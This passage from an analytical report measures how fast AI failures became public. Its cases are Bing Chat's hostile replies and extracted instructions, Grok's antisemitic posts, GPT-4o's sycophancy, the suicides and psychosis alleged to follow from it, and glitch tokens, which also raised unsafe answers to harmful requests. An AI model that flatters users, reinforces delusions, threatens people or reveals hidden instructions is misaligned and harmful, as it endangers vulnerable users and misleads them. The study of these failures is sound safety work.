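| Tay | 23 March 2016 | Within 16 hours | Withdrawal after 16 hours | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Galactica | 15 November 2022 | Within hours | Pause on 17 November 2022 | Under 1 | 2 |
| Bing Chat, from launch | 7 February 2023 | 14 February 2023 | Limits on 17 February 2023 | 7 | 10 |
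| Bing Chat, from first known complaint | 23 November 2022 | 14 February 2023 | Limits on 17 February 2023 | 83 | 86 |
| Gemini's pictures of people | Early February 2024 | Within about two weeks | Pause after about two weeks | Up to about 14 | About 14 |
| Grok | Early July 2025 | By Tuesday of the next week | Filter for hate speech, by about Wednesday | A few | Under 10 |

For Bing Chat, the first report is taken to be the first press story about its hostile replies. The time from release to first report would be a day or two shorter if it ended at users' own posts, and would be one day if it ended at Liu's extraction of the chatbot's instructions.

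### What made them easy to find

Each of these faults is visible in a single output. Someone who reads one antisemitic post by Grok can tell that something has gone wrong without training, comparison with other posts or a year-long study of users. The background rate is practically zero, since search engines do not normally declare love for their users. In the waiting-time formula, T = 1/(n × p × q), these features raise q, the chance that an occurrence leads to a report, because almost everyone who sees the fault recognises it and blames the right product.

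Users can record a failure in a second by taking a screenshot, but screenshots are weaker proof than they look because anyone can fake one. Willison at first thought the argument about the Avatar film was a prank. He decided it was real because it resembled other people's examples and the user's posting history seemed genuine. The leaked instructions were convincing for a similar reason, as several people had extracted nearly the same text by different methods. If the model had made up the text, it would probably have given each of them something different. People were persuaded because strangers could reproduce the faults, which anyone with access could try to do for free.

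The prospect of publicity also encourages chatbot users to report failures. A user who posts a screenshot of a strange reply can reach millions of readers, while a doctor who reports a side effect fills in a form and may never hear of it again. Publicity raises q further, and it also raises p, the chance of failure per exposure, because readers try to provoke the fault themselves. Roose did so after seeing the screenshots, and many of Tay's users tried to from the start. The formula treats p as fixed, so it will tend to overestimate the wait for more examples once the first are public.

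Finally, n is large. Mehdi told NPR that the new Bing had reached a million testers and that the bad conversations were "literally a handful". He meant this as reassurance, but it also shows that a failure can be discovered after only a few occurrences when q is high. According to Microsoft, about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, well past the 15 questions at which it said the trouble arose. Suppose there were 100,000 conversations a day, of which 1,000 were that long. If one in a hundred of those turned hostile, there would be ten hostile conversations a day. If one in ten of those users posted the result, the expected wait for a report would be one day.

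Microsoft's average ratings would not have revealed such a fault. In the first week, users gave 71% of the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up. Even if every answer in the hostile conversations had received a thumbs-down, the average would have barely changed.

A less conspicuous fault in the same product shows how much q matters. Microsoft's launch demonstration included a summary of the clothing company Gap's finances with many made-up figures. The audience could not tell, because an invented profit margin looks like a real one. Dmitri Brereton found the errors by checking the demonstration against the original documents, and the errors were public by 15 February. Brereton also made a mistake, according to Willison, who repeated his complaint that a vacuum cleaner in the demonstration had no cord and later learned that a corded version existed.

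Suppose that one conversation in 20 contains a wrong figure, one user in 1,000 checks it, and one in 100 of those who find an error posts it. With 100,000 conversations a day, there would be 5,000 wrong figures a day, 500 times the number of hostile conversations in the previous example. But q would be one in 100,000, so the expected wait for a report would be 20 days instead of one.

Omissions are even harder to notice. In February 2025, an X user asked Grok for its instructions and found that it had been told to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An answer that leaves out a source looks complete, so users would have had little reason to take a screenshot of one.

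### Failures that became famous

The median wait for a public report across the five products is a few days, counting Bing Chat from its launch. This figure shouldn't be generalized to all AI failures, because these were chosen for being famous, and vivid failures that appear soon after a launch become famous more easily.

Looking only at famous failures can make discovery seem much faster than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that AI products have 100 failures, of which 20 are vivid and take 3 days to find, and 80 are inconspicuous and take 400 days. If half of the vivid failures and one in forty of the inconspicuous ones become famous, a list of famous failures would contain ten vivid ones and two inconspicuous ones. The median time to discovery would be 3 days for the list but 400 days for all 100 failures. A longer list chosen in the same way would have the same bias.

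Being found quickly also helps make a failure famous. Journalists were already writing about Bing in the week it launched, so they reported its bad replies that week, but they had not reported a complaint about an obscure trial in November. The November complaint came to light only because the February replies had made people curious. Other chatbot failures may have had similar early histories that nobody looked for, in which case the waits in the table are too short even for the cases it contains.

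### What the drug and software records would have predicted

The press first reported hostile replies from Bing Chat seven days after its launch in February 2023. Among the withdrawn drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the median time from launch to the first published report of the side effect was four years, so someone relying on drug records would have expected a wait about 200 times as long. Microsoft took ten days to limit conversations. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that software flaws were repaired a median of three years after they were introduced, which is about 110 times as long. Counting from the November complaint instead lowers the ratios to about 18 and 13.

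Part of the overestimate comes from comparing typical drug side effects and software flaws with a chatbot failure that is remembered because it was found quickly. It would be fairer to check whether the side effects and flaws share the features that made Bing Chat's fault easy to notice. A hostile reply appears seconds after the question that provoked it, and nothing else could have caused it. Most drug side effects that took a long time to find, such as rofecoxib's heart attacks, lack these features.

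The Johnson & Johnson vaccine is the closest comparison, because its clots were also very rare without the product. Officials paused its use after 45 days, which is longer than Bing Chat's ten days but shorter than the 86 days counted from the complaint. Some extra delay is expected, because the clots took a week or two to appear and had to be diagnosed. The logic of drug surveillance therefore applies reasonably well here, if the comparison is with a harm that almost never occurs without the product rather than with the median drug.

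Software flaw lifetimes overestimate how long Bing Chat's failures took to find for a different reason. They mostly describe latent flaws, whereas a long enough conversation could set off Bing Chat's hostility. The leak of its instructions is a better comparison because it resembles a security flaw, in that a user had to type a particular kind of request to get them. Even so, it took only a day. Willison had named prompt injection the previous September, so the method was already known, and it required only plain English and access to the chatbot. People also find some software flaws soon after release because they know where to look. But a three-year median also includes flaws for which nobody yet has a method, and the quick discovery of the leak is no evidence that Bing Chat had none of those.

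## GPT-4o: flattery noticed in days, harm to users recognised over months

In April 2025 OpenAI took three days to recognise that an update had made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, flatter its users excessively. The model may also have caused more serious harm, which took much longer to become public. Some heavy users developed delusions, became dependent on the chatbot or harmed themselves, and relatives and doctors suspected that ChatGPT had contributed. The press began reporting such cases about a year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. By October 2026 OpenAI had retired the model, and nobody had established how much of the harm it had caused.

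### Flattery that passed the tests

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It spent the next two days monitoring user feedback and its own data, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore made its first correction three days after the release began and finished removing the update after five.

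OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users noticed anyway, probably because they could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. If GPT-4o had been this flattering from its first day, they might have taken longer to complain.

The cause was partly a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter account from the week of the rollback, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

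Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions of a product. The users liked it, as expected, since OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. Testing it on a million more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. Raters rewarded the model's flattery, whereas Wentworth had worried about faults that raters overlook.

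The model also did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, but none of them measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision. As with Bing Chat, someone noticed the problem before the launch but didn't persuade anyone to act.

### A year of slower reports

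According to Futurism, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, predicted in August 2023 that chatbots could reinforce delusions. GPT-4o was released nine months later. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that he has since received many inquiries from chatbot users and especially their relatives.

| Date | What happened | Months since GPT-4o's launch |
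|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Østergaard publishes his warning | −9 |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | 0 |
| Early May 2025 | OpenAI links flattery to mental health risks, and Rolling Stone describes users with delusions | 12 |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | 15 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of distress | 17 |
| November 2025 | Seven more parties sue, and Danish researchers release a study of hospital records | 18 |
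| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 21 |
| 7 October 2026 | American researchers publish a similar study | 29 |

By the end of July 2025, the subject had reached policymakers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy was a response to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people whom ChatGPT's answers had sent "spiraling". If discovery is dated to the first prominent press reports, the discovery latency was about a year from GPT-4o's release, or about 29 months if the problem began with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

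The second starting date may be better for some cases. Alice Carrier, a Canadian web developer, died by suicide in July 2025 at 24. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports her mother's allegation that Carrier had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times since January 2024. The earliest of those conversations took place about four months before GPT-4o's launch, so they must have been with an older model.

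The flattery update also cannot explain the best-known case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*. He died by suicide in April 2025, about two weeks before the update. If ChatGPT contributed to his death, the fault was in an earlier version, and withdrawing the update could not have fixed it.

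Still, the flattery episode may have helped people recognise the harm to users, which took longer to notice. In its May account, OpenAI acknowledged that excessive agreement could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

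### What courts and clinicians had established

As of mid-October 2026, no court is known to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths or illnesses. Raine's parents allege that the chatbot encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court filing, as described in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company claims that Raine told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11. It also claims that he had asked people around him for help without success, and that he was taking more of a medication that he said worsened his depression. His chat logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against the full conversations.

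On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 13 lawsuits, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy counts 12 in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and quotes a motion describing eight of them. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In a procedural ruling in April, a federal judge let a separate suit over a death continue because he doubted that the state proceedings would settle all its issues (Daily Journal, 2026). He did not address what caused the death.

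Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), those eight mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They could therefore win without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

Clinicians have been cautious too. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, notes that it is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes one of the better-documented cases, a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted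 medical advice. The transcripts are good evidence of what the chatbot told him, but he was diagnosed with a drug-induced episode, and nobody can tell how he would have fared with the drug alone.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability combines with a model's tendency to agree and to invent facts. This mechanism is plausible, especially after April 2025, and gives researchers a reason to measure the effect, but they can't infer the effect's size from the mechanism alone. Merck's naproxen theory was also plausible, but when researchers measured naproxen's effect, they found it far too small to support the theory.

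### Half a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, the first group is about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million.

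These numbers do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because OpenAI did not give a background rate for comparable people who do not use it. The table shows what the 0.07% would mean under three invented background rates.

| Share of comparable non-users with the same signs | Share of users | Difference among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.07% | 160,000 more people a week |
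| 0.07% | 0.07% | None |
| 0.09% | 0.07% | 160,000 fewer people a week |

The word "comparable" matters because people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more. Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on psychosis, that 500 people in a population of a million have symptoms, and that 20% of them use ChatGPT, compared with 10% of everyone else. About 0.10% of users would then have symptoms, compared with about 0.04% of non-users. Someone who compared only those percentages would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT more than doubled the risk.

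The 0.07% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI says its detection system has to allow some false positives to catch enough real cases. When real cases are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false positives than real cases. If 0.01% of users really had these signs, and the system caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.06% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.07% of users, but only about one in eight of those would be a real case. OpenAI does not report its system's error rates, so the true share could be well below its estimate, or above it if the system misses many cases.

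The same post has better evidence on how GPT-4o behaved. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared its answers in difficult conversations with those of a newer model, GPT-5. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers on severe mental health symptoms and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide. These ratings don't measure what happened to users afterwards. The experts agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, whereas almost anyone could see that Bing Chat's threats were a fault. This suggests that much of GPT-4o's behaviour, if it was harmful, would not have looked harmful in a screenshot.

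### Two searches of hospital records

Østergaard's group searched psychiatric records from September 2022 to June 2025, covering nearly 54,000 patients in central Denmark, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of these, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use, including 11 cases of delusions and 6 of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to relieve loneliness.

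Mentions became more frequent over time, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to growing awareness among the staff who wrote the notes. He also calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, since the search could find only what staff had written down. Both points are reasonable, so the study reveals little about how common the problem is or whether it is growing.

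Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They started with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, and looked for mentions of AI in the notes of those with a psychotic disorder. They classified 28 patients as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had worsened their symptoms. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28, and to have brought on symptoms in only three who were previously healthy.

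Of the 28 cases, 24 dated from after GPT-4o's release. Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with the model's sycophancy but say that their design cannot establish causation. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 57% of the study period came after the release, and a constant rate would have put 16 of the 28 cases there. The rest of the excess could easily come from growing chatbot use and from doctors learning to ask about it. Only 15 of the cases had documented ChatGPT use, and some of the later cases date from months when most users had moved to newer models.

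Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose notes mentioned only harmless chatbot use. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006) and may mean that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable. But doctors probably also ask more about recent habits when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time.

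Bergson and colleagues add that their prevalence estimate, 28 out of 215,712 or 0.013%, "converges" with OpenAI's figures. Their estimate is the share of psychiatric patients whose doctors recorded a harmful use of AI over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are the share of ordinary users (or messages) showing possible symptoms in a week. Even if both were perfectly accurate, they could differ by a factor of a hundred, so it is hard to see why they should agree.

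The greatest weakness of both studies is that nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German clinic, cites surveys in which 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for mental health, but reports that few estimates exist for patients. If a quarter of the Vanderbilt patients used chatbots, the 28 cases would be 0.05% of users, compared with 0.013% of all patients. Neither study had a comparison group of similar patients who did not use chatbots.

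Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparability. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* cites a 2025 Dartmouth trial in which Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression significantly more than being on a waiting list did. This is a reason not to assume that chatbots are harmful on balance, although a therapy chatbot is a poor guide to GPT-4o's effects. Trials of ordinary size are also too small to detect an effect on psychosis. If 3 in 10,000 people developed psychosis each year without the chatbot and 6 in 10,000 with it, a trial would need about 78,000 people per group, followed for a year, according to the sample-size formula used earlier.

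### How much this resembles rofecoxib

Suicide and psychosis have a background rate, as heart attacks did in the rofecoxib case. They are less common than heart attacks in elderly patients, but doctors can nearly always find another explanation for them, such as earlier illness, drugs or a family crisis. OpenAI offered this kind of explanation in its defence in the Raine case, and it may be partly true even if the chatbot made matters worse.

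As with rofecoxib, the harm may build up with continued use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related point about a 14-year-old who died after months of talking to a chatbot made by another company, Character Technologies. No single message had to cross a safety threshold for the relationship to end badly. A test that grades answers one at a time would therefore miss this kind of harm, much as a six-month drug trial misses side effects that take longer to appear.

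People with delusions may be even less likely to blame a chatbot than arthritis patients were to blame a painkiller, because they don't think they are deluded and the chatbot agrees with them. Many of Østergaard's inquiries came from relatives, which is consistent with this. *The Parallel Consultation* adds that some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they have discussed with it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, users objected so strongly that it restored the model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Most of them presumably just preferred its style, but a product that people like this much will generate fewer complaints than its harms warrant.

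Merck and OpenAI each held the most useful data on their own products, but outside researchers studying ChatGPT have nothing comparable to the FDA's files on rofecoxib. In early October 2025, an article in Psychiatric Times (2025) reported no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. OpenAI published its estimates three weeks later, but nobody outside the company could check them. Lawsuits can make some evidence public, as they did with Merck's memorandum, but only in the cases of people who sue.

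OpenAI has more detailed records of use than Merck had. Merck could not have known how many tablets each of its millions of customers swallowed or how they felt that evening. OpenAI can see how long each person talked to the model and what both sides wrote, and its A/B tests already give different versions to different groups. A trial with 78,000 people per group would involve about 0.02% of OpenAI's weekly users. To study psychosis, OpenAI would have to ask participants for access to their medical records, and it would be unethical to assign people to a version that the company believed to be more dangerous. But it could compare two versions that it considered equally safe and count signs of distress as well as thumbs-up ratings.

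OpenAI can also change the product for everyone at once, without waiting for proof of harm. In October 2025 it estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced answers that fell short of its standards on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance by 65–80%. Merck's main options were to add a warning or withdraw its drug, and withdrawal would have deprived some patients of a drug that was easier on their stomachs. Users lose less when a chatbot is made more careful, although OpenAI has since acknowledged complaints about overly cautious and preachy answers. The delay between suspecting harm and acting on it can therefore be much shorter for a chatbot than for a drug, even if the harm takes a similar time to suspect.

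### When the product changes before the study ends

Frequent changes make slow harms harder to measure. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months, from 13 May 2024 to 13 February 2026, apart from an interruption in August 2025. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that only 0.1% of users chose it each day by the end, and that business customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

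If researchers had started a study on launch day, spent six months enrolling people, followed each of them for a year and taken three months to analyse the results, they would have finished on the day OpenAI retired GPT-4o. If the harm took 18 months to appear, only people who had started using the model by mid-August 2024 could have used it for long enough to be harmed. Bergson and colleagues' paper came out almost eight months after the retirement.

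GPT-4o also changed during those 21 months. OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year, and the flattering version lasted less than a week. Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 1999 and 2004, so researchers could combine trials from different years. Combining cases from different versions of a chatbot makes sense if the harm comes from something the versions share, such as being agreeable and available all night, but it could mislead if the harm comes from one training signal that OpenAI later removed.

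Evidence about a retired model is still useful if its successors behave similarly, and a newer model may not behave better. In OpenAI's tests on difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models did badly on them, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. Still, the August version was newer than GPT-4o, and it would have been a mistake to assume it was safe during the roughly two months before the October version.

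Allegations of harm continued after GPT-4o. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Habib's parents blame his death on conversations he had with ChatGPT between January and April 2026. OpenAI retired GPT-4o during those months, and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, about four months after releasing it. Someone who uses ChatGPT over months can therefore talk to several models, even if they think of them as one. OpenAI could tell from its logs which model a person was using at each stage, but psychiatrists usually note only that the patient used ChatGPT.

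## Glitch tokens: a flaw that waited four years for someone to look

Some faults in language models, unlike the harms attributed to GPT-4o, stay hidden because hardly anyone types the input that triggers them. In early February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that OpenAI's models could not repeat certain strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", and answered with unrelated words, evasions or insults. The strings had been in a public file since February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model.

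### In the vocabulary but not in the training text

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a post about these strings, gives the example of "Hello world!", which GPT-2's tokeniser turns into the numbers 15496, 995 and 0. A token often includes the space before a word, which is why " SolidGoldMagikarp" begins with a space.

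Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, usually with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, which are roughly characters, and finds the two that most often occur side by side in a sample of text. It adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token and repeats the search, treating the pair as one unit, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which for GPT-2 was 50,257 tokens. A long string gets its own token only if it is common in the sample.

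The model then learns to use the tokens by training on a different body of text, which developers usually filter more carefully. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and training adjusts those numbers when the token appears. If a string was common in the tokeniser's sample but almost absent from the training text, the model learns almost nothing about it and behaves almost arbitrarily when someone types it.

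Rumbelow and Watkins offered this as a partial explanation, because many of the strings looked like text from online shops' internal pages, game logs and Reddit threads. Willison suggested that " davidjl", for example, comes from a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed that a tiny source can be enough to produce tokens. In StarCoder2, a code-writing model whose developers published the tokeniser's data, they traced several tokens in Swiss German dialect to one file of solutions to a word game.

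Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. It had to build " TheNitrome" before it could build " TheNitromeFan", and the shorter token remained even though the longer one almost always replaces it. *A new class of glitch tokens* reports that the fragment " practition" occurs only 13 times in OpenWebText, a large public collection of web pages, mostly in misspellings or words broken across lines.

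### Found while studying something else

Rumbelow and Watkins were developing a way to generate prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. The method relies on related words having similar embeddings, so they sorted the vocabulary into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one. The same few strange strings came up in run after run, where they had expected a typical word from each cluster. Many of these strings lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

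Web searches explained little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 designed to follow instructions behaved more oddly. When they asked it to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered "You're a jerk." It also gave different answers to the same request at a setting that should have made its output repeatable.

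They then asked GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It seemed to get a few thousand wrong, and they gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50. ChatGPT failed on 374. About 241 of these were ordinary confusions, such as repeating "bsite" as "website", and about 133 were what the researchers called "truly weird". At one request a second, the GPT-3 stage would take 14 hours. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have run that stage earlier, and GPT-2's embeddings had been available to inspect since 2019.

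### Why users had not reported it

Some people must have typed these strings, since they include forum usernames and bits of code. Suppose a model had a million conversations a day, one in ten million contained such a string and produced a strange answer, and one in a hundred of those users blamed the string and reported it publicly. The first report would then take 1,000 days on average, by the waiting-time formula.

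One in a hundred is probably too high. GPT-2 and GPT-3 often produced nonsense, so one more bad answer would hardly stand out. A user would have had to vary the request to discover that the string was responsible. Rumbelow and Watkins could see the pattern because they already had a list of suspicious strings.

Like Heartbleed, this flaw went unnoticed in a heavily used shared component until specialists found it. The developers of GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, for instance, reused the GPT-2 tokeniser for their own models. But the same vocabulary did not cause the same faults in every model. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in the largest version of GPT-2 and 200 in GPT-J, whose training text probably differed more from the text used to build the tokeniser. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. So 2019 is the right starting date for this class of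 flaw, but perhaps not for its most famous example.

Glitch tokens are harder to repair than the OpenSSL flaw, which a new version fixed by adding one check. A trained model depends on its vocabulary, and removing a bad token can damage good ones. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried deleting the merge rules that produce bad tokens. To remove "rastructure", for instance, they had to stop the tokeniser from building "Infrastructure" in the usual way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the deletions repaired 37% of the bad tokens but broke 10% of the good ones, which left more bad tokens than before.

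Their own method leaves the tokeniser unchanged. Just before the model receives a bad token, the method replaces it with shorter tokens that spell the same string. This repaired 85% of the bad tokens across ten models. OpenAI seems to have found a remedy for ChatGPT quickly, since Rumbelow and Watkins reported by 14 February 2023 that it appeared to have been patched, but GPT-3 still misbehaved on OpenAI's page for developers.

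### Once people knew what to look for

By the spring of 2024, researchers had automated the search. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a tool that relies on these tokens' tendency to cluster. It took about 80% less time than testing every token, but on average it found only 63% of the glitch tokens.

Land and Bartolo's method works on any model whose weights are public. During training, many developers shrink all of a model's numbers slightly at each step, so the embedding of a token that never appears tends towards zero. A very small input embedding is therefore suspicious. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and for these Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused. They then calculate how far each token's embedding e points away from that average u:

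d = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

If the two point in the same direction, d is 0, and the token has probably had little or no training. The researchers test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token the obvious next word. If the model gives the token a probability below 1% every time, they count it as confirmed as undertrained.

The researchers checked this shortcut on OLMo, an open model, by also testing its whole vocabulary. The full test confirmed 191 glitch tokens out of 49,575. The shortlist of 993 had caught 175 of them, or 92%, with a fiftieth of the testing.

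Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The number depended heavily on whether the tokeniser and the model were trained on similar text. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same dataset for both, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. A version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, which uses an extended OpenAI tokeniser, had 2,450.

OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new tokeniser on 13 May 2024. The AI Incident Database credits Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, with discovering the next day that the tokeniser's Chinese vocabulary was polluted. He posted a list of the 100 longest Chinese tokens on GitHub. According to *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*, only three were everyday expressions, and the rest were terms used in gambling or pornography. Users found that these tokens could make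 the model give unrelated answers. Experts told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had probably not cleaned the tokeniser's data well enough.

The table gives the discovery latency for models released before and after this class of flaw became known. The date for Meta's Llama 2 is the date of an earlier study, which Land and Bartolo credit with finding several of the model's bad tokens.

| Model | Release | Bad tokens publicly known | Latency |
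|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | February 2023 | 4 years |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | February 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Early February 2023 | About 10 weeks |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | By February 2024 | Up to 7 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 1 day |

Knowing about the flaw explains only part of the fall from four years to one day. Far more people were examining OpenAI's models in 2024 than in 2019. Cai's discovery was also easier, because anyone who reads Chinese can see that a pornography advertisement does not belong in a vocabulary, whereas " SolidGoldMagikarp" just looks like a username. The discovery ten weeks after ChatGPT's release was partly luck, since Rumbelow and Watkins happened to be studying embeddings that winter. Llama 2 shows that knowing about a type of flaw is not enough if nobody promptly tests for it.

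The reduction in effort is better evidence. In 2023 two researchers found the flaw by accident and had to work out what it was. A year later, anyone could download Land and Bartolo's tool and run it on a new open model.

Developers could have run such checks before release, but bad tokens kept appearing, including in GPT-4o, which came out 15 months after Rumbelow and Watkins's post. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) examined nine vocabularies used by 23 models and found that polluted Chinese tokens were widespread. In 2026, Tang and colleagues tested ten models and classified 12% to 20% of the vocabulary as bad, but that does not mean the problem has grown. They count a token as bad if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and models often miscount the letters in familiar words.

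### A similar-looking fault found in three days

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their evidence for GPT-6 is a user's bug report about endless repetition, which could have other causes. Their source for Opus 5, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a different fault. When a user's short message refers to something below it but only a dash follows, the model may continue the message as if the user had not finished writing. The words and the dash are common, so the fault is unlikely to come from a lack of training on them.

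The case is a useful contrast because ordinary users could easily trigger it. Willison noted the release of Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. By the night of 27 July, the behaviour was spreading on X, according to Austin’s Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026). The latency was about three days, without any earlier knowledge of the fault. But *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that the same message seemed to work on Opus 4.8, an older model. If so, the fault could have been found earlier, and may have become public only because of the attention around a new release.

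### How far the case generalises

Glitch tokens have done little known harm, which may have given people less reason to look for them. But when Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them, compared with 6.1% after the repair. An attacker could use glitch tokens even if ordinary users seldom meet them.

The search was also unusually easy because OpenAI publishes its tokenisers. Anthropic had published one for Claude 2, and Land and Bartolo used it to identify likely problem tokens, some of which caused trouble in Claude 2.1. None of them seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a different tokeniser. Without that tokeniser, outsiders could not identify likely problem tokens in the same way, so they could not tell whether Claude 3 had bad tokens of its own. Most faults in a model's behaviour are harder still to search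 for, because there is no list of 50,257 possible triggers to work through.

One class of flaw also can't show how long others will take to find. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* describes how researchers in 2023 got ChatGPT to reveal long passages of its training data, including personal information. This flaw was also latent, but it became known at most 13 months after ChatGPT's public release.

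## AI agents in 2026: unauthorised actions found after days or months

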